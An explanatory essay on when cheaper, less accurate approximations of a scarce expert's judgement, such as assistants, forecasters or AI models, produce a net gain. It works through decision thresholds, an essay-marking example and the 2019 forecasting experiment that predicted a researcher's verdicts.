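# Extending a Scarce Expert with Weaker Approximations: When Wider Coverage Yields a Net Gain

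## The problem of one trusted expert and many cases

Many organisations depend on one trusted expert, such as a senior reviewer, an experienced grant officer or a moderator the whole forum respects, who doesn't have time to judge every case. The usual solution is to have a cheaper substitute imitate the expert on the remaining cases. The substitute can be junior staff, a crowd of forecasters, a formula or an AI model. It will be wrong more often than the expert would be, but it can judge far more cases. Whether using it is worthwhile depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes, how many more cases it reaches, what it costs, and what would otherwise have happened to the extra cases.

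Ozzie Gooen's *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018) illustrates the problem with an invented reviewer, Samantha, who scores research papers for quality from 1 to 10. Her procedure is long and thorough, and many people trust the result, but she can read only a small fraction of the papers people want her to score.

Gooen proposes having other people predict Samantha's scores. In his simplest version, the predictors get a batch of 100 papers and a month to work on it. For each paper, they submit a probability distribution over the possible scores, so a predictor might put most of the weight on 6 and 7 and a little on 3. At the end of the month, a random draw picks 10 of the papers, and Samantha scores them in her usual way. Comparing her scores with the predictions shows how good the predictions were. After several batches, outsiders know how accurate the predictors are and how best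 to combine their forecasts.

The draw has to come after the predictions. Predictors earn money partly according to how well they match Samantha on the papers she scores, so anyone who knew the ten in advance would study those and guess at the rest. Since nobody knows, predictors have good reason to take every paper seriously. The random draw also makes the ten papers an *audit sample*, a fair test of the approximation's errors. If the forecasts are close to Samantha's scores on those ten, they are probably about as close on the other 90. Gooen also considered letting her pick out the doubtful papers herself, which may use her time better but gives up the fair test. Ten papers are a small sample, which is one reason to run the batch more than once.

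At the end of the month, 10 papers have Samantha's own verdict. The other 90 have forecasts of the verdicts she would have given, along with a record of how far off such forecasts have been in the past.

In principle, the batch could hold 1,000 papers with no extra work for Samantha, but the rewards would cost more. A team tried the method in 2019, with forecasters predicting a researcher's verdicts on claims about the Industrial Revolution. They pointed out in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that the rewards have to grow in proportion to the number of claims. In the companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, they wrote that the method moves the bottleneck from researchers to prize money and competent forecasters.

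Gooen distinguished two benefits of such a scheme. Scaling gets many more papers evaluated, and sooner, while what he called amplification improves Samantha's own verdicts. Predictors might learn which arguments and data she cares about and write summaries that save her time and perhaps sharpen her scores. The summaries could also pull her towards whatever the predictors want her to think, and Gooen advised care with that kind of feedback. Scaling can help the expert indirectly too, because a reviewer who no longer has to worry about the number of papers could spend 40 hours instead of 4 on each of the few that the draw picks. He expected scaling to matter much more than amplification, at least early on. The 2019 team then used "amplification" for the whole method, so the word now covers both benefits, but whether a less accurate imitation adds anything is a question about scaling.

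One commenter on the 2019 work doubted that the method amounts to more than having employees. A manager with 100 questions could hire ten people, give each ten questions and pay them according to how good the answers look. A member of the team replied that forecasters can see the current combined forecast, compete with one another and learn from it, and that a systematic process produces accuracy statistics that looser arrangements do not. Both seem right, because employees who try to decide as their boss would are also imitating an expert, and the same arithmetic applies to them, but without an audit sample the boss has little idea how well they do it.

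Others have proposed similar designs. The day after Gooen's post, the economist Robin Hanson published *How To Fund Prestige Science*, in which each scientific paper has a small chance of being carefully assessed by historians some 30 years later, and traders bet in the meantime on what the historians will conclude. Later historians may also re-examine the earlier verdicts, a check that Samantha lacks. Two years earlier, Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, had proposed that a forum use a machine-learning model to predict what its trusted moderator would do with each comment. The model needs some signal to predict from, as does every scheme of this type. Christiano's uses the reactions of ordinary users, and prediction cannot work if the moderator is the only source of information about which comments are worth showing.

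Gooen thought that once people had collected enough human predictions, they could train machines to make predictions instead. Researchers can now skip collecting the human predictions first. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same rubric that human experts use at The Unjournal, which arranges evaluations of research papers, and compared the model's ratings with the experts'.

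### The terms, applied to a pile of essays

A university lecturer might have 300 student essays and time to read only 30 of them properly. For each essay, she decides whether the student should rewrite it. A rewrite takes the student a weekend, which is wasted unless the essay had a serious flaw. Two assistants who know her standards can skim the other 270 and send back the ones they think she would send back.

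The lecturer is the *expert*, the trusted judge whose time is limited. The assistants are the *approximation* because they try to reproduce the lecturer's verdicts. A marking checklist or an AI model used in their place would also be an approximation.

The *default* is what happens to an essay that neither the lecturer nor the assistants read, and a gain is an improvement on that default. Suppose unread essays pass as they stand. An assistant who passes a good essay then changes nothing. She does good only when she sends back a flawed essay, and harm only when she sends back a sound one. Now suppose the department makes every student with an unread essay rewrite it. The same assistant, with the same judgement, does good by passing sound essays and harm by passing flawed ones. The value of an approximation therefore depends on what would happen without it.

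*Coverage* is the number of cases that somebody handles: 30 essays if the lecturer works alone, 300 if the assistants take the rest.

The *relative value* of the assistants is the average good their reading does per essay, measured from the default, divided by the average good the lecturer's reading does. This definition requires an expert whose own reading does some good on average. At a relative value of one half, an assistant's skim helps the students half as much per essay as the lecturer's full reading. At zero, the students are as well off on average as if nobody had read their essays. Relative value can also be negative, when the assistants send back so many sound essays that the wasted weekends outweigh the useful ones.

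The 2019 team's default was the estimate its expert made in three minutes per claim, before doing any research. By the measure of value in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, one group of forecasters did worse than that estimate.

Relative value is different from the rate of correct answers. If only a few essays in the pile have serious flaws, an assistant who passes every essay without reading it will agree with the lecturer on nearly all of them, but her relative value is zero. The 2019 paper gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a venture capitalist asks a crowd to predict which start-ups he will back. The crowd always answers "no investment" and is right 99 times in 100, but the one company it misses would have earned more than the rest of the portfolio combined.

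### Agreeing with the expert and being right

*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, the approximation matches the expert. Samantha's ten papers measure it, and her predictors earn money for it. Gooen said explicitly that predictors in such a system would forecast what a particular evaluation process will produce, and rarely the true value of anything.

But the lecturer can be wrong. Inzlicht (2026), an academic who had spent six months ranking 30 students for a federal award and sifting 200 job applications, wrote that he has little confidence in his comparative judgements, even when grading student papers. He knows that a candidate's place in the pile and his own mood skew them. Suppose our lecturer is harsh on unusual essays. Assistants who predict her perfectly will repeat that harshness across 270 more essays, so assistants who ignore her quirk will serve the students better even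 though they agree with her less.

The incentives make this worse. The commenter who compared the method with ordinary employment also observed that it doesn't reward predictors for telling the expert that she is systematically biased, whereas a manager who grades research by hand can give credit for that. In 2019, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* proposed asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction, which partly solves this. Someone who predicts the expert well and still disagrees with her evidently understands her reasoning and rejects it. Such a person may know something she doesn't and is worth listening to, but the disagreement doesn't establish who is right.

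When several experts judge the same case, their disagreements make the problem visible. *Just Ask the Model*, a later version of the Unjournal study that covers 60 working papers in economics and social science, therefore allows for disagreement among human reviewers when comparing the AI model with them. With only Samantha, there is no such disagreement to examine. Finding out whether the lecturer is right takes evidence from outside the marking, such as whether the students she sent back to their desks write better essays the next term. Without such evidence, people usually assume that the expert is right. The 2019 team did so openly, treating its researcher as unbiased to calculate the forecasts' value.

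### Ten per cent of the quality for one per cent of the cost

The 2019 team thought it highly implausible that forecasters could do every kind of intellectual work at a reasonable price. But it wrote in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* that work done at "say 10% of the quality, but at only 1% of the cost" could still be very worthwhile. Its example was a reviewer facing hundreds of factual claims. Forecasters would make a first pass, settling the easy claims and flagging the hard ones for senior researchers. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* restates the claim, saying that forecasters provide "10% as much value, but at 1% of the opportunity cost" (the value of what people could otherwise have done with their time), and calls this a good return on investment.

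The team gave both figures as illustrations, not measurements. In its own experiment, a forecast cost more per question than the expert did.

Changing "quality" to "value" makes the claim safer. This team defined value as improvement on the expert's quick first estimate, so 10% as much value is a relative value of one tenth, which is small but above zero. If the cost is 1% of the expert's, the claim is hard to dispute as a statement about the return on each hour or pound. With "quality", there may be no improvement at all. Assistants whose reading is a tenth as good as the lecturer's might help the students slightly, make no difference, or waste many of their weekends, and the percentage alone does not settle which. People who argue for wide, rough coverage over narrow, careful work probably have this riskier version in mind.

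A good return can still produce a small gain, because cheap readers are useful only while there are essays left to read, and the lecturer has 300. Conversely, the team noted that forecasters might be worth having even if each unit of spending on them returns less than the same spending on the expert, because they work in parallel and can answer more questions in a given time than she could. If the lecturer has no hours left, a better return on her time doesn't help with the remaining essays.

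### What the verdicts are for

The claim also doesn't specify how the verdicts will be used. The same assistants, making the same mistakes on the same essays, can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another.

In the example so far, someone acts on every case. Each essay goes back or passes, each decision affects one student, and the benefits and harms add up across all the essays. Forum moderation works the same way, since every comment stays up or comes down. In such settings, wider coverage multiplies the approximation's average effect per case, whether that effect is good or harmful.

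Suppose instead that the department has one prize to give and wants the best essay. Misjudging middling essays now does no harm as long as none of them wins. Even a rough reader has the advantage of reading all 300, including strong essays that the lecturer's 30 may well have lacked. But she will also overrate some essays, and her top choice is quite likely to be one of them. Success in choosing the best case depends on how well the scores track true merit, especially near the top, and on how many candidates there are.

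The dean may instead want to estimate an average, such as the share of this year's essays that have a serious flaw. If the assistants are too strict on some essays and too lenient on others, their mistakes largely cancel. If they are too lenient throughout, having them read more essays will not reduce the error. But if the lecturer drew her 30 essays at random, the dean can compare her verdicts with the assistants' on those essays, estimate how lenient the assistants are, and correct the figure for all 300. *AutoEval Done Right* applies the same idea to evaluating AI systems, using a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a much larger set of labels produced by a model.

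## When wider coverage makes up for lower accuracy

The department could have its two assistants replace the lecturer and mark all 300 essays, or it could let her keep marking her 30 and give them only the 270 she would never have opened. People who argue for wide, rough coverage often don't say which of these they mean, but the assistants have to be much better to justify replacing her than to justify marking the essays she wouldn't have reached.

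### Replacing the expert

Take as the unit of value the good that the lecturer does, on average, by reading one essay. Her 30 essays are then worth 30. If the assistants have a relative value of one half and read all 300, their work is worth 0.5 × 300 = 150, and the students are better off with them. In general, an approximation that replaces the expert does more good than she did when

relative value × the approximation's coverage > the expert's coverage.

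This is the *replacement rule*. If the assistants read 300 essays and she would have read 30, they need a relative value above 10%. The rule assumes that the essays she would have read are much like the others. It includes only benefits, so any difference in cost must be counted separately.

Under the replacement rule, we can't tell whether rough work that provides 10% of the value at 1% of the cost is a net gain without knowing how many cases there are. The money that pays for 30 of the lecturer's readings would pay for 3,000 skims, worth 0.1 × 3,000 = 300, or ten times as much as her readings. But the pile holds only 300 essays, so the students would get 0.1 × 300 = 30, the same value as she provided alone. The department would save 90% of the bill, since 300 skims cost as much as three of her readings. That is a fair reason to switch if it can spend the money on something useful, but not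 if she draws the same salary either way. With only 200 essays, the skims would be worth 20, and the students would be worse off.

### Taking the cases the expert would never reach

If the lecturer keeps her 30 essays, the alternative to an assistant's skim is that nobody reads the essay. The assistants no longer have to match anything she does. They only have to do more good per essay than they cost:

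relative value × the expert's gain per case > the approximation's cost per case, including any expert time it uses.

This is the *extension rule*, and it does not include the expert's coverage. Applied to the 10% and 1% claim, it gives a much more favorable answer. The assistants' 270 skims do as much good as 27 of the lecturer's readings. Added to the 30 she does herself, they nearly double the benefit, and they cost as much as 2.7 of her readings. Strictly, we also need to know whether her own reading is worth its cost, because both percentages only compare the assistants with her. But the margin is wide. Even if one of her readings did only a fifth as much good as the money spent on it, a skim would still do twice as much good as the money spent on it.

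Supporting the skims can take enough of the expert's time to use up that margin. Suppose the lecturer spends a tenth as long on each skim as on a full reading, answering the assistants' questions and checking their verdicts. The 270 skims then take as much of her time as 27 full readings, which leaves her time to read three essays herself. The skims are worth 27 full readings, so the total is back to 30. When her hours are fixed, there is a net gain only if each skim takes a smaller fraction of her time for a full reading than the fraction of a full reading's value it provides, even before counting the assistants' pay.

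Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report security flaws. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that worthless submissions sometimes take "a long time to debunk". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Those reports improved curl, but finding them took up the maintainers' scarce time.

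### A lower return that is still worth buying

Suppose the lecturer's reading costs £20 per essay and does £60 worth of good, a return of £3 for each pound. An assistant's skim costs £5 and does £10 worth of good, a return of £2. If the lecturer had more hours to sell, it would be better to spend every pound on her. The £1,350 that 270 skims cost would buy 67 or 68 of her readings, which would do about £4,050 worth of good, compared with £2,700 from the skims.

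But if she has no more hours, she can't do those extra readings. Spending the £1,350 on the assistants would bring £2,700 of benefit, or £2 per pound, which is a good return unless the department could get more by spending the money on something else. The same reasoning applies to the forecasters who did best in the 2019 experiment, who returned roughly three quarters as much per unit of cost as the researcher they were predicting.

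The expert's hours may not be firmly fixed. A department can often relieve a lecturer of committee work, pay her overtime or, given a year, train a second lecturer. Extra hours from the expert would be a better purchase than the assistants' time at her old price, or at any price below £30 a reading. At £30, her return would fall to the assistants' £2 per pound spent. It seems worth finding out what more of her time would cost before accepting a lower return.

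### Where relative value comes from

So far relative value has been a single number. For yes-or-no decisions, it is possible to work it out from the errors.

Enlarge the pile to 1,000 essays, of which 50 have a serious flaw. The *prevalence*, meaning the share of cases in which acting is right, is 5%. Acting means sending an essay back, and the default is to let it pass. A rewrite that fixes a serious flaw is worth 10, after allowing for the student's weekend. A *false alarm*, which here means sending back a sound essay, costs 1. The average gain over the default is then

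gain per case = prevalence × hit rate × benefit − (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × loss,

where the hit rate is the share of flawed essays that the reader sends back and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound essays that she sends back. A *miss*, a flawed essay that the reader lets through, carries no separate cost, because the essay would have passed anyway.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this quantity the "utility of the method". He multiplied the profit by the number of true positives, subtracted the loss times the number of false positives, and divided the result by the number of cases. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, still uses his formula.

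Suppose the lecturer catches 95% of flawed essays and sends back 2% of sound ones. Her gain per essay is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.02 × 1, or 0.475 − 0.019 = 0.456, so she gains about 46 on 100 essays. The assistants catch 80% of flawed essays but send back 20% of sound ones. Their gain per essay is 0.40 − 0.19 = 0.21, a relative value of 46%. If they read all 1,000 essays, they gain 210, so the students would do better with the assistants even though they are less accurate than the lecturer.

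Now suppose a needless rewrite often spoils a good essay as well as wasting the weekend, so that each false alarm does 3 units of harm. The lecturer sends back so few sound essays that her gain falls only to about 42. The assistants are as accurate as before, but their gain per essay becomes 0.40 − 0.57 = −0.17, so over 1,000 essays they do 170 units of net harm.

| Cost of one false alarm | Lecturer reads 100 essays | Assistants read all 1,000 | Lecturer reads 100, assistants read the other 900 |
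|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 210 | 235 |
| 2 | 44 | 20 | 62 |
| 3 | 42 | −170 | −111 |

The assistants' gain reaches zero when a false alarm costs about 2.1, but replacing the lecturer with them stops making sense at about 1.9. Between these values, they would be a bad substitute for her but would still add something on essays she would not have read. In the row for a cost of 2, they add only 18 units over 900 essays, which almost any wage would cancel.

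At a cost of 3, wider coverage increases the harm. Assistants who read 100 essays do 17 units of harm, and those who read 10,000 do 1,700. If relative value is negative, no amount of coverage satisfies either rule, and the cheapness that made wide coverage attractive makes large-scale harm easy. Before expanding a small scheme because it is cheap, the people running it should therefore establish whether its average effect is positive or negative.

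The default for unread essays matters just as much. Suppose all unread essays had to be rewritten and each false alarm did 3 units of harm. The assistants would then spare 760 students a needless rewrite, which prevents 2,280 units of harm, and wrongly pass 10 flawed essays, which does 100. That is a net gain of 2,180 units, compared with a net loss of 170 under the other default.

### How likely a flaw has to be

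Whether the assistants' verdicts help or harm comes down to how often they are right when they act. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the standard rule for a single case. Act when the probability that acting is right, times the benefit, exceeds the probability that it is wrong, times the loss. Rearranged, that means acting when

probability > loss / (benefit + loss).

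With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 1, the lecturer should send back any essay with more than a 1 in 11 chance of a serious flaw, about 9%. With a loss of 3, she should send an essay back only if the chance exceeds 3 in 13, about 23%. The rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which covers when doctors should treat a patient who may or may not have a disease.

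*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit as the difference between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and the loss as the same difference for a patient who doesn't. Both are measured against what would otherwise have happened, as gains are here. The paper also warns against counting the same outcome twice. If doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot, the chance of that event counts toward both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment. The equivalent mistake with essays would be to count them as flawed only if a rewrite would improve them, and then to reduce the benefit because some rewrites don't help.

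The same threshold applies to a group of verdicts taken together. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a prediction model beats never acting exactly when the share of its flags that are correct exceeds the threshold. The assistants send back 230 of the 1,000 essays, and 40 of those (17%) have a serious flaw. The assistants therefore do net good if the harm of a false alarm is 1, which sets the threshold at 9%, but net harm if it is 3, which raises the threshold to 23%. The size of the effect depends on how far the share of correct flags is from the threshold and on how many essays the assistants send back.

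This makes it fairly easy to check whether there is a net gain. When the default is to let essays pass, the department can draw a random sample of the essays that the assistants sent back and ask the lecturer how many deserved it. It doesn't need to know how many flawed essays the assistants missed. If the default is to send everything back, Hoessly's result applies in reverse, and the department should sample the essays that the assistants passed. The share of these with a serious flaw has to be below the threshold, and the actual share, 10 in 770, is below it.

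The loss and benefit are harder to estimate. A student may give a wasted weekend more weight than the lecturer would, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to their threshold for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment. But only the ratio of loss to benefit affects whether the net gain is positive, and a rough range is often enough. Decision curve analysis, which medical statisticians introduced in 2006, handles the uncertainty by calculating the gain at every reasonable threshold and, as *Decision curve analysis* explains, comparing it with the gain from acting on everyone and from acting on no one. In the essay example, people who agree that the loss from a false alarm is less than a fifth of the benefit of a needed rewrite can agree to use the assistants without settling the exact ratio.

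Even when each false alarm loses 3, the assistants could produce a net gain if they marked how sure they were. Suppose that of the 230 essays they sent back, they were confident about 50, of which 25 were flawed, and doubtful about the other 180, of which 15 were flawed. Sending back only the 50 gains 25 × 10 − 25 × 3 = 175, whereas sending back all 230 lost 170. When a false alarm loses only 1, dropping the doubtful essays still raises the gain from 210 to 225, because 15 in 180 is just under the 9% threshold. Much of the harm in the table comes from treating weak and strong suspicions alike.

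This is a good reason to collect probabilities from an approximation, as Gooen's scheme does, instead of bare verdicts. If the probabilities are right on average at every level, so that about 30% of the essays marked "30%" turn out to be flawed, acting only above the threshold cannot be worse than the default on average, apart from the cost of the readers. Hoessly repeats a proof of this from earlier work. The guarantee fails when the readers' probabilities are too high. Sound essays then cross the threshold, so a smaller share of the essays sent back are flawed. The danger is greatest when the threshold is higher than the prevalence, as it is with the essays. Only 5% have a serious flaw, and the threshold is 9% or 23%.

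### Why "80% accurate" is not enough to go on

The assistants give the right verdict on 80% of flawed essays and 80% of sound ones, so they are 80% accurate whatever share of the essays is flawed. The table shows that readers with that accuracy can gain 210 or lose 170.

Even when the loss per false alarm is fixed, accuracy alone doesn't determine the net gain. Among 1,000 essays, 80% accuracy means 200 wrong verdicts. If all 200 are false alarms, the readers have caught all 50 flawed essays, and with a loss of 1 per false alarm they gain 500 − 200 = 300. If they instead miss all 50 flawed essays and send back 150 sound ones, they lose 150. An organisation that chose by accuracy would prefer a reader who passes every essay unread, and so scores 95% while catching no flaws, to the assistants who gain 210.

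Accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves this and gives the example of criminal sentencing, where judging by accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. The paper also reports a review of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, carried out with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML and FAccT. The count depends on the model having read the papers correctly, but relying on accuracy is a familiar habit. Someone choosing an approximation from published results will often find its accuracy but little about which errors it made.

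Choosing a test's cut-off by a better summary of accuracy, such as the Youden index, can still produce a test that many people would be better off ignoring. The index is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a test can't score well just by passing everything. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried it on data from the Framingham Heart Study, using 4,658 people, of whom 1,403 died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They built a model from age, sex, blood pressure and a few other measurements, and chose the cut-off with the best Youden index, a predicted risk of about 31%. They then calculated how useful the resulting yes-or-no test would be to people with different thresholds for treatment. As a person's threshold moved away from 31%, the benefit quickly dropped below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

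Test results can also mislead when flawed essays are more common in the test than in the real pile. If a developer tests an essay-marking model with the assistants' error rates on 100 flawed and 100 sound essays, 80 of the 100 essays it flags will be flawed. In the real pile, where sound essays outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, only 17% of the flagged essays will be flawed. Both figures are correct, but only the 17% should be compared with the threshold.

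### When the best cases go first

The calculations so far assumed that the 900 essays the lecturer doesn't read are like the 100 that she does. That holds if she picks hers at random, but experts often start where they expect to do the most good. A moderator starts with the comments that drew the most complaints. A lecturer who knows her students would begin with those who struggled last term.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 flawed essays are among the 100 she picks. She gains about 284 units by reading those 100, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1. The other 900 contain only 20 flawed essays, or 2.2%. The assistants catch 16 of them, which gains 160 units, but they also send back 176 sound essays, which loses 176. This leaves the students 16 units worse off than if nobody had read the 900.

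A trial of the assistants on the full pile would not reveal this. They would still gain 210 across all 1,000 essays, because the pile as a whole hasn't changed, but that total combines a gain of 226 on the 100 essays the lecturer reads anyway with a loss of 16 on the rest. Both rules now give the opposite answer from before. The assistants are worse than the lecturer as a replacement, 210 against 284, and using them to extend the lecturer's coverage lowers the total gain by 16.

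With these error rates and a loss of 1, checking further essays reduces the total value once the prevalence among them falls below about 2.4%. At that point, the benefit from catching 80% of the flawed essays equals the damage from sending back 20% of the sound ones. With a loss of 3, the break-even prevalence is about 7%. An approximation's relative value therefore varies from pile to pile, falling steadily as flaws become rarer. With a loss of 1, it is 67% when a tenth of the essays are flawed, 46% at the original 5%, 17% at 3%, and zero at 2.4%. The lecturer, with her much lower false-alarm rate, could go on doing some good until only about one essay in 500 had a flaw.

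The assistants would also stop being useful if more than about 29% of the essays were flawed. The department would then do better to return every essay for a rewrite without reading it, because the flaws the assistants miss would do more harm than the needless rewrites they prevent. Pauker and Kassirer described the same pattern for medical tests, which are useful only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, she should treat without testing.

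Cancer screening is an example of extending a fallible test to people who are less and less likely to benefit. *Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen* sorted the participants in an American trial into ten groups by their predicted risk of lung cancer, and compared those screened by CT scan with those screened by chest X-ray. In the three highest-risk groups, fewer of the people who had CT scans died of lung cancer. In the three lowest, nobody in either arm died of lung cancer, so CT scans had no deaths to prevent. Results in the fourth to sixth groups were mixed, and the 46 deaths there were too few for a firm conclusion. These death counts leave out the harm from false alarms, so they show that the benefit runs out at low risk, but not where screening starts to do net harm.

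*Mortality outcomes of low-dose computed tomography screening for lung cancer* modelled screening in urban China and found that the number of deaths avoided depended most on the prevalence of cancer in the screened group. It recommends screening people aged roughly 55 to 75, a range that includes only 63.9% of the people between 45 and 80 who are likely to have lung cancer. It recommends this narrower coverage partly because screening younger people gains little and partly because people over 75 are more vulnerable to the procedures that can follow a scan.

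The leftovers may be worth reading even if fewer than 2.4% of them are flawed, because that figure assumes that the assistants wrongly send back a fifth of the sound essays in any pile. Essays the lecturer skipped because they looked fine may look fine to the assistants too. If the assistants sent back only 5% of the sound essays among the leftovers and still caught 80% of the flawed ones, reading them would be worthwhile as long as more than about 0.6% were flawed. In the example, the assistants would then gain 116 on the 900 essays instead of losing 16. But the remaining flaws may be well hidden, in which case the assistants would also catch a smaller share of them.

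It also isn't enough for the probabilities to be right on average across the whole pile, because they can still be wrong for the leftovers. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, where the threshold for treatment is 50%. The model gives each person a risk of either 80% or 20%, and both figures are exactly right for the group as a whole. But only 40% of the men rated at 80% have the condition, so treating them does harm, and 60% of the women rated at 20% have it, so leaving them untreated does harm. Assistants whose forecasts look right on average over 1,000 essays could likewise be overconfident about the 900 that the lecturer would normally skip. To find out, she would have to judge a random sample of those 900.

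## Experiments in predicting an expert's verdicts

The assistants' error rates in the essay example were invented, but the 2019 experiment provides some measured figures. Its expert was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for a series of posts checking claims in non-fiction books. The forecasters submitted predictions on Foretold, an online prediction platform.

### The set-up

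Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of technology and industry in Western Europe since 1750, and added a question about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe had. She rated how much each claim mattered to the book's thesis, from 1 to 10, and spent three minutes on a first estimate of whether it was true. Each estimate was a probability distribution. For example, if she expected to think a claim 70% likely to be true after ten more hours of research, but was unsure of that, she might spread her distribution widely around 70%.

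Nineteen forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research, and explained their reasoning in comments. The team had recruited them through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting experiments. Some were very experienced forecasters, while others were just comfortable with numbers. The team averaged their final predictions, with equal weights, into one forecast.

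Eight of the ten claims were then chosen at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours judging them. The organisers gave her the sources and models from the forecasters' comments, but first removed every probability and general opinion. After reaching a verdict, she could read everything the forecasters had written and change her mind, but she never changed a verdict.

Hiding the opinions stopped her from copying the forecasters, but she still relied partly on evidence they had found. A persuasive source found by a forecaster could shift both the forecast and her verdict in the same direction, so the forecasts probably matched her verdicts better than they would have if she had worked alone. The team acknowledged this and proposed repeating the experiment without showing her the comments.

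The team also checked whether Van Nostrand was consistent, since nobody can predict verdicts that vary at random. She spent another three hours on each of two claims. For the other six, she reread her notes a week later and gave new verdicts. The team found her highly consistent, but the six rereadings mainly tested whether she turns the same evidence into the same numbers, not whether more research would change her mind.

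### The payment rule

Forecasters received a base fee and a bonus proportional to how far they outperformed the combined forecast. The team measured performance with a logarithmic score, which for a true-or-false question is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the right answer. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes receive large negative scores.

Suppose the combined forecast gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. With logarithms to base 2, an answer of 70% scores 0.49 better than the combined forecast if the claim is true and 0.74 worse if it is false, so her expected gain is 0.12. If she exaggerates to 95%, she gains 0.93 if the claim is true but loses 3.32 if it is false, for an expected loss of 0.35. Honest forecasts therefore pay best, and copying the combined forecast earns nothing beyond the base fee.

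*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* points out a drawback of the rule. A forecaster who shares a useful source improves everyone else's predictions, which makes the combined forecast harder to beat. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would see them. A reader also worried that a bonus with a low cap would give people little reason to work hard. A team member conceded that the incentives were imperfect, but said that the people who earned most had generally submitted thoughtful forecasts.

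### How close the forecasts came

The combined forecast scored about −0.5 on average, while Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4. The team compared a score of −0.5 to giving a 70% probability to something that then happens, and −4 to giving it roughly 5%. On this reading, the combined forecast put about eleven times as much probability on her eventual verdict as her own first estimate had. The comparison is loose because the forecasters were predicting whole distributions, not true-or-false answers.

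After the experiment, the team ran a slightly modified version with crowdworkers from the online platform Positly, paying them about $15 an hour and offering the top three a $35 bonus. The crowdworkers' combined forecast also scored about −4.

The first group scored higher than the crowdworkers on every question, but forecasting skill may not explain the difference, because the crowdworkers had several disadvantages. They didn't know that the person who had chosen the claims would also judge them, so they knew less about whose verdicts they were predicting. They put in less effort and used simpler distributions that risked large losses. However, when the team plotted 95% confidence intervals for the two groups over time, the intervals overlapped for roughly 80% to 90% of the experiment.

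### What the forecasts were worth

The team calculated a benefit/cost ratio by dividing the forecasters' value, as a percentage of Van Nostrand's, by their cost, also as a percentage of hers. It estimated the cost from a survey of participants, counting the value of their time and of the good they might otherwise have done with it. A combined forecast for one question cost 120% of what it cost to ask Van Nostrand. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the ratio as 73% in its introduction and 72% in its results. Working backwards,

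relative value = benefit/cost ratio × relative cost = 0.72 × 1.20 ≈ 0.86.

So a forecast provided about 86% of the improvement that her own research did, far above the 10% in the team's illustration. The cost was also far above the illustration's 1%.

To measure value, the team treated the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the true answer. It scored her first estimate, the combined forecast and her final distribution against that answer. It then compared how much the combined forecast and the final distribution improved on her first estimate, giving more weight to the claims she had rated as important.

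The logarithmic scores give a similar result for the forecasters, who closed 3.5 of the 4 points (88%) between her first estimates and a perfect score. The crowdworkers did very slightly better than her first estimates on the logarithmic score, but their value was negative. The team tentatively suggests that the crowdworkers' forecasts were less accurate about the average of her final distribution but sometimes captured its spread better. Whether the crowdworkers helped therefore depends on whether a user wants a single best guess or a range that reflects the uncertainty.

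A reader made the related objection that the forecasters were supposed to predict a whole distribution, but the value measure gives the most credit to a forecast tightly clustered around the average. An overconfident forecast centered near that average could even score higher than Van Nostrand's own final distribution, producing a relative value above 100%.

### Why 86% could easily have been lower

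Relative value depends on the default, which was poor here. A score of −4 suggests that some of the three-minute estimates were much too confident. With only eight verdicts, one very bad estimate could account for most of that score, since one score of −25 and seven of −1 would average −4. One of the team's hypotheses was that most of the forecasters' value came from making the estimates less certain. The team also found that blending the forecasts with a flat distribution, which treats every answer as equally likely, would have improved them.

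Van Nostrand could have widened her first estimates with almost no extra effort. If that had raised their average score to −2, the forecasters would have closed 1.5 of the remaining 2 points, for a relative value of 75%. If it had raised the score to −1, their relative value would have been only 50%, and the benefit/cost ratio would have fallen to about 42%. The forecasts would be equally good in both cases. An organisation that wants to know what forecasters add should therefore compare them with the best quick estimate the expert can make, including one wide enough to reflect how little she knows after three minutes.

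Using fewer forecasters, however, could raise the benefit/cost ratio, because most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each question. If each of the 19 forecasters cost the same, two of them would cost about 13% as much as asking Van Nostrand. If those two supplied just over half of the gain, their relative value would be about 43%, and the benefit/cost ratio would be above 3.

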